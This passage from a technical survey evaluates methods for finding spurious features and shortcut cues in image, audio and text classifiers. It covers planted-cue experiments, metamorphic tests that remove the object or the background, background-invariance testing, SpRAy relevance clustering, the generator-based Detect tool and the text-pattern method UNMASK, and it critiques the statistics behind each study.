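Four of the models did significantly worse without the planted sound. The dog model did not, so Bolaños and colleagues treated the clock as a cue that the model had not learned.

The method first silences short stretches of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's answer. It keeps the most important tenth and has six audio-language models describe them in words. Another language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class and are absent from the other classes. A description counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

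The method clearly named three of the four learned cues but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues score this as a failure, which makes the missed-case rate 25 percent. They argue, however, that the vague description still exposes the shortcut, since a person could listen to the clips and identify the sound. Counted that way, the rate is 0. Both figures are uncertain because there were only four cases, and a method that misses half of all cues would still find all four about once in 16 attempts.

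The evidence for a learned shortcut is also weakest for wind. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and even the bird model trained without wind scored higher on the windy ones (0.845 compared with 0.762). Some of the drop in the table may therefore come from harder clips rather than the missing wind. For liquid, the comparison model scored 0.829 on both sets, so the large drop there is much better evidence of reliance.

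Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, in that none of the planted sounds turned up in the results for models that hadn't learned them. But the method produced "Crowd Noise", "Beep" and "Explosion" for the applause model trained without laughter. Crowd noise may be a natural cue, since 21 of the 30 clips carried crowd-related labels, while "Explosion" was probably a misdescription of the clapping. The planted design can't settle such cases, because the right answer is known only for the planted cue.

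### Simple cues and complex ones

Delzer and Bender studied how the choice of cue affects both learning and detection. They made small training sets of 800 pictures in which a cue agreed with the class 98 percent of the time, then tested the models on pictures where it did not. They sorted the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of class and cue.

| Task | Cue | Validation accuracy | Average over groups | Worst group |
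|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Sex of the person | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

Validation accuracy stayed high because the validation pictures contained the same correlation. The first two models relied almost entirely on the cue. The hair model relied on it less, probably because a network must combine many facial details to detect a person's sex but can detect background brightness directly.

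The complex cue was also harder to find. Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the relevance maps of many pictures into groups of similar ones. They wanted the groups to show which pictures contained the cue. They had nine data sets, made up of two versions of each task in the table and one medical set with a natural correlation. For four of the nine, SpRAy gave no usable labels. These included both versions of the hair task, one version of the tissue task and one of the smile task. (Their text and their results table disagree on which smile version failed.)

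Four in nine isn't quite the rate of missed cases, because labelling nearly every picture correctly is harder than noticing that a cue exists, and maps for individual faces do show the smile model responding to the watermark. But Delzer and Bender knew what the cue was and still needed extensive tuning for some of the successes. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the results.

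The experiments were mainly meant to compare ways of correcting the models. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent, coming first on six of the nine data sets. It alters a picture until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If, for example, the face still isn't smiling and only the watermark is bolder, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with the original label. This raised the average over groups from 51.1 to 94.5 percent for the small squares, but only from 72.7 to 79.1 percent for hair colour, and it brought no improvement on the second version of the tissue task.

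The altered pictures are close to metamorphic tests, because the network's answer should stay the same when only the watermark changes. They still need an oracle to judge whether only the watermark changed. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, but a tester looking for an unknown cue would not have such a network.

### Dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds

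Spawrious, the set of computer-generated dog pictures, has more realistic planted cues than a white square. Lynch and colleagues used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four breeds on six backgrounds, and an automatic captioning model to discard those without a visible dog. All the training methods they tried reached 98 to 99 percent accuracy on new pictures with the same pairings of breed and background as in training. On unfamiliar pairings, a standard network with ordinary training scored 71 to 77 percent.

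Accuracy was lower, falling to as little as 53 percent, in some versions where the correlation links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. Two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two others, and the test pictures swap these pairs of backgrounds. No single background identifies a breed, so a tester who examined one breed and one background at a time might underestimate the problem.

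The errors suggest that accuracy dropped because the network relied on backgrounds, and not just because unfamiliar pictures are harder. In one version, the network had seen most of its labradors on snow, and it often labelled dachshunds on snow "labrador". Lynch and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the models learned the planted cues. Spawrious measures how well models perform when backgrounds change, but it does not test whether any method can discover the cue.

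### Writing the cue into the model

It is also possible to skip the training data. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, took one classifier for smiles and another for arched eyebrows and combined them:

biased smile score = smile score + 0.3 · eyebrow score

Nobody has to check whether this model learned the cue, because the formula contains it. Cohen and colleagues altered a photograph to lower the smile score and measured what happened to the separate eyebrow classifier:

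relative change = change in eyebrow score / change in smile score

The result was 0.01 for the original smile classifier, meaning the alteration left the eyebrows almost untouched, and 0.97 for the biased one. The method detected the cue clearly, but this was a single illustrated example, and it worked because a classifier for eyebrows was available. A cue without its own classifier would not have shown up in the numbers, although a person might still have noticed it in the altered photograph.

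### The missing comparison

None of these six studies compares coverage, mutation testing and metamorphic testing on the same models. None examined mutation testing at all, and Usman and colleagues examined only coverage. We can't tell from results on different models and cues which of the three methods misses the fewest spurious features.

The digits with the white square would be a good place to start. Experimenters could train one network on the poisoned digits and another on clean ones, and give the testers only ordinary test digits. They could then compare the two networks' coverage scores, mutation scores and violated metamorphic relations. A relation that adds a white square to the corner would expose the backdoor at once, but only someone who already knew about the square would be likely to choose it. For a fair comparison, the experimenters would have to fix the relations before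 anyone chose the cue.

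## Metamorphic tests that remove the object or the background

A tester can remove the whole background without first suspecting a particular cue, such as the white square. This only requires knowing where the object is, which many data sets record. Tian and colleagues define two metamorphic relations on this principle, one for pictures with the object removed and one for pictures with the background removed.

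### The two relations

In the first relation, MR-1, the tester corrupts the object and leaves the background alone, and the network should then give a different label, or the same label with less certainty. In the second, MR-2, the tester keeps the object and corrupts everything else, and the network should give the same label as before.

A network that labels an empty hillside as sheep would tend to violate MR-1, because the background alone is enough to produce the label. A network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach would instead tend to violate MR-2, because it depends on the usual background to identify the animal.

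MR-1 requires a measure of certainty. Tian and colleagues use the smallest gap between the probability of the chosen label and that of any other class:

certainty = min |p(label) − p(j)| over all other classes j

For the network's top answer, this is the highest probability minus the second highest.

The test uses only pictures that the network classifies correctly, because a wrong label may refer to an object that isn't in the picture. The tester corrupts a region by filling it with black, grey or white, so each picture yields three follow-up inputs per relation. A picture counts as a violation if at least two of the three inputs violate the relation. In ImageNet, the object's region is a rectangle that annotators drew around the object. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labels per picture, the region follows the object's outline.

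### One photograph through both relations

Suppose a network sees a hummingbird at a feeder and gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.90 and the next class 0.04, so its certainty is 0.86. The feeder lies outside the rectangle around the bird. These invented numbers show how the vote works:

| Change | Fill | Top label | Two highest probabilities | Certainty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the bird (MR-1) | black | hummingbird | 0.93, 0.03 | 0.90 | violated |
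| Cover the bird (MR-1) | grey | hummingbird | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.60 | holds |
| Cover the bird (MR-1) | white | hummingbird | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.93 | violated |
| Keep only the bird (MR-2) | black | hummingbird | 0.55, 0.20 | 0.35 | holds |
| Keep only the bird (MR-2) | grey | bee eater | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.05 | violated |
| Keep only the bird (MR-2) | white | hummingbird | 0.61, 0.15 | 0.46 | holds |

The photograph violates MR-1 by two votes to one and satisfies MR-2 by the same margin. The network can recognise the bird alone, and it can also give the same label when the bird is removed. MR-2 doesn't measure confidence, so it doesn't detect the fall in confidence from 0.86 to 0.35 on the black background.

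### Checking the violations by hand

Tian and colleagues first tested three ImageNet classifiers with both relations and found 1,392 violations of MR-1 and 15,198 of MR-2. The percentages in brackets are shares of each network's correct answers.

| Network | Accuracy | MR-1 violations | MR-2 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNetLarge | 82.7% | 826 (2.00%) | 3,634 (8.79%) |
| ResNet101 | 76.4% | 344 (0.90%) | 4,942 (12.93%) |
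| MobileNet | 70.3% | 222 (0.63%) | 6,622 (18.83%) |

Two graduate students then checked random samples and confirmed 419 of 654 MR-1 violations (64.1 percent) and 1,030 of 1,069 MR-2 violations (96.4 percent). In 181 of the 235 unconfirmed MR-1 cases, the picture contained several objects of the class but the annotators had marked only one, so the fill left the others in view. Extra objects don't cause a problem in MR-2, which needs only one of them to remain. In another 32 of the unconfirmed MR-1 cases, the rectangle missed part of the object, such as the upper half of a drilling platform.

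Tian and colleagues call these two percentages precision. The students judged whether the object in each altered picture was gone or still there, but they did not examine why the network had answered as it did. The 96.4 percent therefore means that the tester had built nearly all the sampled MR-2 pictures as intended, not that the network had relied on the background in 96.4 percent of them.

The distinction matters less for MR-1. ResNet101 labelled one picture "goldfinch" even after the fill covered every bird in it. That answer is hard to explain unless the model relied at least partly on what remained.

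Tian and colleagues used ordinary photographs without planted features, so they could not measure how many cases of reliance their relations miss.

### An audit of 21 pretrained models

The same test on more models gave similar results. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, 0.63 to 2.00 percent of correct answers violated MR-1 and 8.79 to 18.83 percent violated MR-2. Three COCO models had higher rates, 4.71 to 5.49 percent for MR-1 and 24.38 to 34.91 percent for MR-2. The COCO rates are probably higher partly because the network has to reproduce all of a picture's labels, so losing one violates MR-2.

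The models often failed on different pictures. Of the ImageNet pictures that violated MR-2 for at least one model, 31.8 percent did so for only one, and fewer than 2.7 percent did so for all 18. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are more likely to be at fault than the pictures. That seems plausible, but chance would produce the same pattern if many answers were close calls and the black fill changed different ones in different models.

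Small objects caused more violations than large ones, and Tian and colleagues advise particular care when the object fills less than 30 percent of the picture. Many of the pictures that most models failed on showed balls, which are tiny next to the players and the sports facilities. Tian and colleagues suspect that networks turn to the background when the object is small. But MR-2 blanks nearly the whole picture when the object is small, so these follow-up inputs are also the strangest, which could explain the violations too. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to show the same object at several sizes against the same real scenes. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a test set from 2025, is about object size and position, so it is better suited to this question than blanked photographs.

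Tian and colleagues also measured how the violations relate to accuracy, this time including wrong answers. Discarding the pictures that violated MR-2 raised the accuracy of the ImageNet models by 8.84 percentage points on average, while discarding those that violated MR-1 raised it by only 1.31 points. They recommend removing such pictures before comparing models. This advice is questionable, because networks are often unsure of answers that change easily, and unsure answers are more often wrong. Discarding these pictures would therefore raise accuracy even if the background had nothing to do with the errors. It would also hide the failures testers are looking for.

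Tian and colleagues trained two networks from scratch, three times each, to see whether training reduces the violations. The MR-2 violation rate fell steeply at first, then levelled off when accuracy did. Ordinary training therefore teaches a network to use the object, but only partly.

### Two relations that rank the models differently

Across the 18 ImageNet models, more accurate models violated MR-2 less often (correlation −0.901) but MR-1 more often (+0.702). The three models in the table show both trends. NASNetLarge is the most accurate of the three and violates MR-2 least, but it violates MR-1 most. A developer who wanted the model that relies least on backgrounds would choose NASNetLarge based on MR-2 and MobileNet based on MR-1.

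Leftover objects don't explain this, because the students confirmed about the same share of MR-1 violations for each of the three models. The reason may be that accurate networks are better at using everything in the picture. They can recognise an object without its background and guess the object from the background.

Later work on newer models gives this some support. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek, 2025) moved ImageNet objects onto real scenes, textures and plain backgrounds and found ConvNeXt-L the most robust of the models tested. But Bersch and colleagues found that ConvNeXt models were among the best at naming a missing object from the background alone, and Neuhaus and colleagues had found ConvNeXt-L worse than the less accurate ViT-B at telling spurious pictures from genuine ones. "Relies on the background" can therefore mean either that a model fails without an object's usual background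 or that it names the object when only the background is present, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

Tian's models date from 2021 or earlier, but newer models still show the same weakness. In Piekarek's tests, even ConvNeXt-L lost up to 6.4 percent on real backgrounds, and the newest models still fell short of human performance.

### When the follow-up picture looks like nothing in the training data

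Blacking out the background of a bird photograph removes the scene, but it also makes the image unlike any ordinary photograph. If the network then changes its answer, it may have relied on the background, or it may respond badly to large areas of black.

One of Tian and colleagues' own checks suggests that the second change matters. They repeated the test on a network called VGG16 with 15 fills instead of three, adding colours such as lime, fuchsia and navy, and again took the majority verdict:

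| Relation | Violations with 3 colours | Violations with 15 colours | Violations with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-1 | 232 | 221 | 169 |
| MR-2 | 5,394 | 6,612 | 5,145 |

They conclude that three colours are sufficient, because the verdicts with three colours and with 15 are strongly associated. But MR-2 violations rose by 23 percent with 15 colours, although the network and the photographs were the same and all the fills removed the same background. At least some violations must therefore depend on the fill. More than a quarter of the MR-1 violations found with three colours disappeared with 15, so a single flagged photograph is weak evidence.

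On the other side, Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy on cut-out objects varied little between black, white and noisy backgrounds. If strangeness were the main cause of the errors, one might expect noise and plain black to have different effects. (They might also just be about equally strange.)

A rectangle around an object includes some of its surroundings, so MR-2 on ImageNet doesn't remove the whole background. An exact outline avoids this, but the filled region in MR-1 then keeps the object's silhouette, which the network might recognise. Tian and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other researchers have found that networks depend more on texture than on shape.

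### How much should the certainty fall?

Another weakness of MR-1, seen earlier with the two-neuron cow network, is that it accepts an unchanged label as long as the certainty falls, even when the label depends entirely on the grass.

Large networks probably pass for the same reason. Most give the object at least a little weight, so covering it usually lowers their certainty slightly. At most 2 percent of the ImageNet models' correct answers violated MR-1, while the models that Bersch and colleagues used named the missing object in about 13 percent of pictures on average. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Bersch and colleagues used other models and filled the gaps with a plausible continuation of the scene. But a relation that required a new label would very likely flag many more answers than MR-1 does.

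An earlier version of the study used a stricter measure. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, gave each removal a score (and numbered the two relations the other way round):

score = (fall in probability / old probability) · (1/old rank − 1/new rank)

Rank 1 is the network's top answer. A low score means the object made little difference. If "hummingbird" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 but stays at rank 1, the second factor is 0 and so is the score. If it falls to 0.30 and rank 2, the score is 0.68 · 0.5, or 0.34. Both results satisfy the published MR-1, but the first is a complete failure under the earlier score.

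A stricter relation may not be better. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "train" may be the best label on the list for a picture of empty railway tracks. A relation that forbids it would flag sensible guesses along with real faults. The relation could instead require a minimum fall in certainty, but someone would have to choose that minimum. Tian and colleagues give this problem as a reason for their design, since the right threshold depends on how badly the tester has damaged the object, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

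### Why use plain colours at all?

The earlier version also placed objects on new backgrounds and painted over them with image-editing tools, but the published study dropped both methods. Using plain fills, Tian and colleagues could treat the object or the background as entirely gone, so they didn't need thresholds for partial damage. They also argue that a plain colour adds few new features. If a tester instead replaces a meadow with a beach and the label changes, the cause could be the missing grass or the new sand. They add that a black patch resembles the image from a blocked camera.

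They had tried inpainting, in which a program fills the hole with a guess at what was behind the object. Their tool, DeepFill, left parts of a pitcher visible in one example. Such tools also needed hundreds of hours of training and about 15 seconds per picture. Quality is now less of an obstacle, since Bersch and colleagues made more than a thousand usable backgrounds with a newer tool. However, they supervised each removal, repeated it where necessary and discarded the failures, because automatic inpainting often left traces of the object.

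The worry about new features is more serious when a tester wants to explain one particular answer than when the tester wants to know whether the model relies on backgrounds in general. If moving a dog from grass to snow changes the breed the model predicts, either the missing grass or the new snow caused the change, and both are background.

### Choosing realistic backgrounds

A model is background-invariant if it behaves consistently when only the background changes. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) observe that black pixels and noise change the quality of a background, which is very different from changing the scene. They also object to choosing scenes at random, as Xiao and colleagues did, because a single average doesn't show whether the model fails on likely scenes or only on absurd ones.

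The published version, by Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, chooses scenes by how closely they relate to the original picture. A recognition program first lists what the picture contains, for example sky and trees. The method then looks for other things that tend to appear in the same pictures:

confidence from a to b = pictures with both a and b / pictures with a

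If 200 pictures contain trees and 80 of these also contain a road, the confidence from tree to road is 0.4. The tester follows such links from sky and trees to field roads, vegetable gardens and water, and then to less closely related things. The tester selects 32 scenes this way and pastes the object into each, excluding scenes that already contain an object from any of the classes under test, because the network might respond to that object instead of the pasted one.

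Liao and Chen avoided generative models for the same reason, although these can blend an object into a scene more smoothly. The model they tried added fish to the sea and an insect to a flower, apparently because it had learned spurious correlations of its own. Fish and insects were both among the nine classes under test.

They then plotted the results for 250 classifiers. Each point in a plot compares a model's responses to two pictures of the same object, and its position shows how far each picture is in meaning from the original. Three machine-learning practitioners judged each model invariant, borderline or not invariant from these plots rather than from individual pictures. Four models with the same average and worst-case accuracy produced visibly different plots. The practitioners judged one of them invariant, one borderline and two not invariant. One of the last two gave wrong answers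 with high confidence, and the neurons that responded most strongly to the object by itself behaved inconsistently when the background changed.

To compare ways of choosing scenes, Liao and Chen measured variety by neuron coverage and consistency by the practitioners' agreement. An agreement of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The combined score is 2 · coverage · agreement / (coverage + agreement).

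| Choice of scenes | Neuron coverage | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Most similar to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 | 0.232 |
| Spread evenly over distances | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| Keywords chosen by CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Keywords from linked contents | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

This is a reasonable use of neuron coverage, since Ren and colleagues also found that coverage reflects variety better than errors. The practitioners agreed easily about the plots for the most similar scenes, but the low coverage value for those scenes is a useful warning, because a model that depends on grass can look perfectly invariant if every new background is another meadow.

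The combined score is harder to interpret. Liao and Chen call coverage "recall" and agreement "precision", but coverage doesn't measure the share of failures found, and agreement doesn't measure the share of correct verdicts. Three people can agree and still be wrong, and nobody had independently established which of the 250 models relied on backgrounds. A simple program trained on the practitioners' verdicts reproduced them about 80 percent of the time, which means the method takes less work to apply but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

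### Comparing near and distant scenes

Pasting an object into a real scene also makes the picture slightly unnatural. Bersch and colleagues therefore compare pasted pictures with each other, so the pasting alone shouldn't favour either one. They combined cut-out objects with 260 backgrounds to produce 953,862 pictures, and ranked each pairing by how much the object's class differed from the class of the object originally photographed there. A hummingbird pasted where another bird had been would rank low, and one pasted where a television had been would rank high.

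All 35 models, including CLIP, became less accurate as the difference grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.46 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Bersch and colleagues still found a fall of 9.93 points after adjusting for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out. In a separate sample, also adjusting for visible edges hardly changed the result. This is much better evidence of reliance on backgrounds than a result from blanked pictures, because strangeness alone explains little of the fall.

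Scenes more distant in meaning may also have lighting or perspective that suits the object less well, and Bersch and colleagues can't fully separate the two effects. The result also depends on their measure of difference, which used the weights of trained classifiers. When they ranked the classes by a dictionary-like hierarchy of words instead, the curve looked different. Natural scenes caused most of the decline. With rooms, streets and other human settings, accuracy more often rose as the difference grew, so a tester who used only indoor scenes might underestimate the problem.

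A wrong answer in such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to detect the object. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and combines what it finds in them. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the right class but the final answer did not. The right class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7 percent of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-best answer, using where in the picture the evidence lay, corrected 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. (They chose the rule's settings on the same pictures, so it may do less well on others.)

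### Measuring the effect before there is a label

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs can use for many tasks. A tester can check whether the background changes these numbers without choosing a label at all. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) proposes a background sensitivity index for this purpose:

index = distance between the two averages / √(variance on background A + variance on background B)

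The paper applies the index to Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, by comparing the averages for the same kind of bird on each background. If the averages are 3 units apart and the variances are 4 and 5, the index is 3/√(4 + 5), or 1. A training method meant to keep the background from affecting the numbers reduced the index to about a tenth of its original value.

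This resembles MR-2, since the bird's representation should stay the same when its surroundings change. But a high index doesn't prove that any answer relies on the background. A model could represent the bird and the water separately, and a classifier built on it could use only the bird, so testers would still need to compare the answers.

### Would these tests find the feeder?

Even when the follow-up picture is well made, a network that relies on a spurious feature can pass both tests if the rectangle around the object includes that feature. For example, when a hummingbird drinks from a feeder, the rectangle around the bird may include much of the feeder. If the network responds only to the feeder, its answer changes when MR-1 covers the rectangle and stays the same when MR-2 keeps it, as the two relations require.

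With an exact outline of the bird, the relations would be more likely to detect reliance on the feeder, because MR-2 would remove the feeder and MR-1 would leave it in place. A violation would still only show that something outside the outline affected the answer, which could be a feeder, a flower or a blurred green garden. To test whether it was the feeder, the tester would have to remove only the feeder.

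## Tests that change one feature at a time

A tester who already suspects the feeder can remove it and compare the model's answers before and after. Several research groups have looked for ways to find features that nobody suspects. One of the older methods is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Delzer and Bender tested on planted cues.

### Sorting relevance maps into groups

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, a program that summarises how a classifier reaches its answers across a whole data set. SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a relevance map for each picture, links each map to the ones most like it, and groups the maps using these links. A person then looks at the pictures in each group.

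Lapuschkin and colleagues found that horse photographs fell into four groups, according to which parts of the image were most relevant to a classifier's answer. The classifier was an older kind that did not use a neural network. In one group, the relevant parts were the horse and rider, and in another they were hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, the relevant part was a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the answer "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

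A neural network trained on the same photographs hardly reacted to the tag, but SpRAy exposed a different cue. The network needed square inputs, so the experimenters had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

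In both cases the groups suggested the cue, and altered pictures confirmed it. Grouping can be fragile, because the tester has to choose the number of groups, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision, and rare cases may be too few to form a group. In Delzer and Bender's training sets, the rarest pairing of class and cue had eight pictures. A relevance map also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the area around the eyes, the network may be responding to glasses, eyebrows or a shadow.

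### How Detect works

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a program that changes features instead of mapping pixels. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. To generate a picture of a face, the version used in the paper computes 9,088 intermediate numbers called channels. Each channel tends to control one visible trait, such as the eyebrows or skin colour.

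Detect first generates a face and runs the classifier on it, then estimates how strongly each channel in the generator affects the classifier's logit. Changing the channels one by one took about 140 seconds, so Chen and colleagues use gradients, which estimate all the effects together in about 6 seconds. They keep the 15 most influential channels in each coarse or middle layer, which control things like pose and shape, and the top 5 in each fine layer, which control texture and light.

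Next, Detect shifts only one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the logit falls by more than 40 percent, the channel counts as influential. A vision-language model then receives the original face, the changed face and a mask showing where they differ, and checks whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several faces determines whether the channel is relevant to the task. Detect classifies influential but irrelevant channels as spurious.

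The formal definitions compare pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in one feature:

relevant: for at least one such pair, true label of x ≠ true label of x′

irrelevant: for every such pair, true label of x = true label of x′

spurious: irrelevant, and for at least one such pair, |logit(x′) − logit(x)| > τ

The experiments use τ = 0.4 · |logit(x)|. Suppose an eyeglasses classifier gives a face with glasses a logit of 5, so that the threshold is 2. The numbers here are invented:

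| Change | New logit | Fall | Have glasses appeared or vanished? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the glasses | −3 | 8 | yes | relevant |
| Lower the eyebrows | 2.5 | 2.5 | no | spurious |
| Make the light warmer | 4.2 | 0.8 | not asked | not influential |

The eyebrows count as a spurious feature even though the classifier still predicts "glasses" and the probability of that label has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.92. This result would satisfy MR-2, which compares only labels.

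The threshold makes most sense for a classifier with a single logit. The boundary between "glasses" and "no glasses" is then 0, so a 40 percent fall in the logit covers 40 percent of the distance to the boundary. With several classes, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes how far a logit must fall to drop by 40 percent.

### Two accurate classifiers that react to different things

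Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network trained in full on these faces. SWAG ViT is a vision transformer whose pretrained layers stayed fixed while a small added part learned the task. They chose SWAG ViT because it is reputed to resist spurious features. They ran both classifiers on 88 random seeds.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
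|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Channels influential on at least one face | 236 | 450 |
| Channels influential on more than one face | 94 | 60 |
| Of these, counted as relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Of these, counted as spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Share relevant | 0.65 | 0.41 |

ResNet50 reacted to frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG reacted more to the width and contour of the face, light strength and exposure. The two models' accuracies don't show this difference.

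The shares in the last row are less reliable than they look because some channels were counted as both relevant and spurious. ResNet50's 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels add up to 104, although there were only 94. SWAG's total exceeds its 60 channels by 35, so more than half of them were counted twice. Presumably the same channel added or removed glasses on some faces and changed only something else on others. By the formal definition, one pair with different true labels is enough to make a feature relevant, so none of these channels should count as spurious. Counting them only as relevant gives relevant shares of 0.72 for ResNet50 and 0.65 for SWAG, which removes most of the gap between the two models.

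Counting altered faces instead of channels supports the original conclusion better. Of the altered faces from these channels, 79 percent involved a relevant change for ResNet50 and 33 percent for SWAG. The classifiers seem to differ, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whether one counts faces or channels. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG's fixed layers prevented it from adapting to the task, but this is only a guess, because the comparison covers two models that differ in both design and training.

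### Comparisons with SpRAy and Mimicry

Chen and colleagues also wrote their own version of SpRAy and applied it to the eyeglasses task. SpRAy's calculations suggested nine groups, but a plot of the maps showed a mostly continuous cloud, and several groups centred on the glasses. A person couldn't tell from these groups whether the classifier was responding to the glasses or to something that goes with them. Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy does not reliably identify such patterns.

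This is a fair point about subtle features on or near the object, but it is weaker support for ranking the two methods in general, because nobody had planted a cue for either to find. SpRAy did find the source tag and the blue padding, and a face generator might not have a channel for either.

The other comparison was with Mimicry, a test generator that all three had helped to develop. Mimicry mixes the internal representations of pictures from different classes until the result lies close to the classifier's decision boundary, so it changes many features at once. On 50 seeds per task, a version of Detect without the vision-language judge was faster and kept the pictures closer to the originals. For eyeglasses it took 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 for Mimicry. The 1.3 seconds probably leave out the 6 seconds for ranking the channels, but even with those included Detect would be over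 ten times as fast. For cars, Mimicry got closer to the boundary, and for dog breeds there was no clear winner.

Speed and closeness to the decision boundary matter for generating tests, but they don't help much in identifying spurious features. Detect is better suited to this because it changes one feature at a time. If changing many features together flips the network's answer, the tester doesn't know which of them was responsible.

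### One case is enough

Under the formal definition, a single pair of pictures is enough for a feature to count as spurious. For any classifier, there is probably some possible face on which lowering the eyebrows shifts the logit by 40 percent. This is especially likely near the decision boundary, where a logit of 0.1 only has to fall below 0.06. The definition therefore can't distinguish a classifier that depends on eyebrows in most pictures from one whose logit shifts this much on a single pair.

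The experiments are somewhat stricter because the main results exclude channels that mattered on only one face, which removed 390 of SWAG's 450 influential channels. Two faces is still a low threshold, and a tester deciding whether to retrain a model would want to know how often a feature matters and by how much on average.

The definition also doesn't require the feature to correlate with the label in the training data. Darkening a photograph can lower a classifier's confidence that someone is wearing glasses because the glasses are harder to see, and a human would become less sure too. Detect would report the exposure as spurious whether the network had learned that people with glasses tend to appear in bright photographs or the glasses were harder to see.

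### A generator that separates features imperfectly

The test assumes that only one feature changes, but StyleGAN's channels don't separate features perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, they score 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the representation that Mimicry uses. If a channel for eyebrows also makes the frames of the glasses slightly fainter, the fainter frames could lower the classifier's confidence. The judge would still see the glasses, so the test would wrongly attribute the drop to the eyebrows.

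Chen and colleagues count a channel as relevant if it clearly changes something relevant and only slightly changes something else. This avoids calling glasses spurious because the shading around them also changed. The rule doesn't help with the eyebrow example, where the relevant change is the small one.

A generator can vary only what it has learned to draw. If every hummingbird in its training pictures appeared with a feeder, it might have no channel that removes the feeder and leaves the bird, so the strongest spurious correlations could be the hardest to test. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from generators trained on large, varied collections of pictures and then adapting them with a few thousand pictures from the task. The tests would still miss a cue that is absent from all of these pictures, or one that the generator draws but has no separate channel for.

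### A judge that is also a learned model

The oracle in Detect is a vision-language model, so its mistakes become mistakes in the test. Chen and colleagues compared seven such models with people, using 1,069 answers from 69 participants. The models found it harder to judge whether a change was relevant than to detect whether a face had glasses. The team chose a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, because it was one of the two that agreed best with people about relevance and it took little compute to run.

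The judge's agreement with people shows that it can tell whether glasses appear or vanish, but that is all it checks. Changing thick black frames to thin transparent ones leaves the glasses in place, so frame style counts as irrelevant and appears among ResNet50's spurious features. Yet the frames are part of the glasses, and a classifier that is less sure about faint frames may be working correctly.

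For car detection, the researchers did not use a judge. The generator produced only images of cars, so they treated every influential feature as irrelevant, including colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast. This reasoning holds if every altered image still shows a recognisable car.

### Retraining on the generated faces

Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80 percent original photographs and 20 percent generated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 99.7 percent, and accuracy on generated faces close to the boundary rose from 93.5 to 100 percent.

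These held-out faces came from the same generator as the retraining faces, and the same judge labelled them. More importantly, the experiment didn't measure reliance on eyebrows or clothing after retraining. The classifier got better at deciding unclear cases of glasses, but it could still have relied on other features. Running Detect again on the retrained network would have checked this more directly.

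### The same idea for text

A program can check text for many features exactly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such checks to search for spurious features in text classifiers. In its main task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4o, a large language model, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*. It proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and statistical tests on two separate parts of the data reduced these to the ten strongest.

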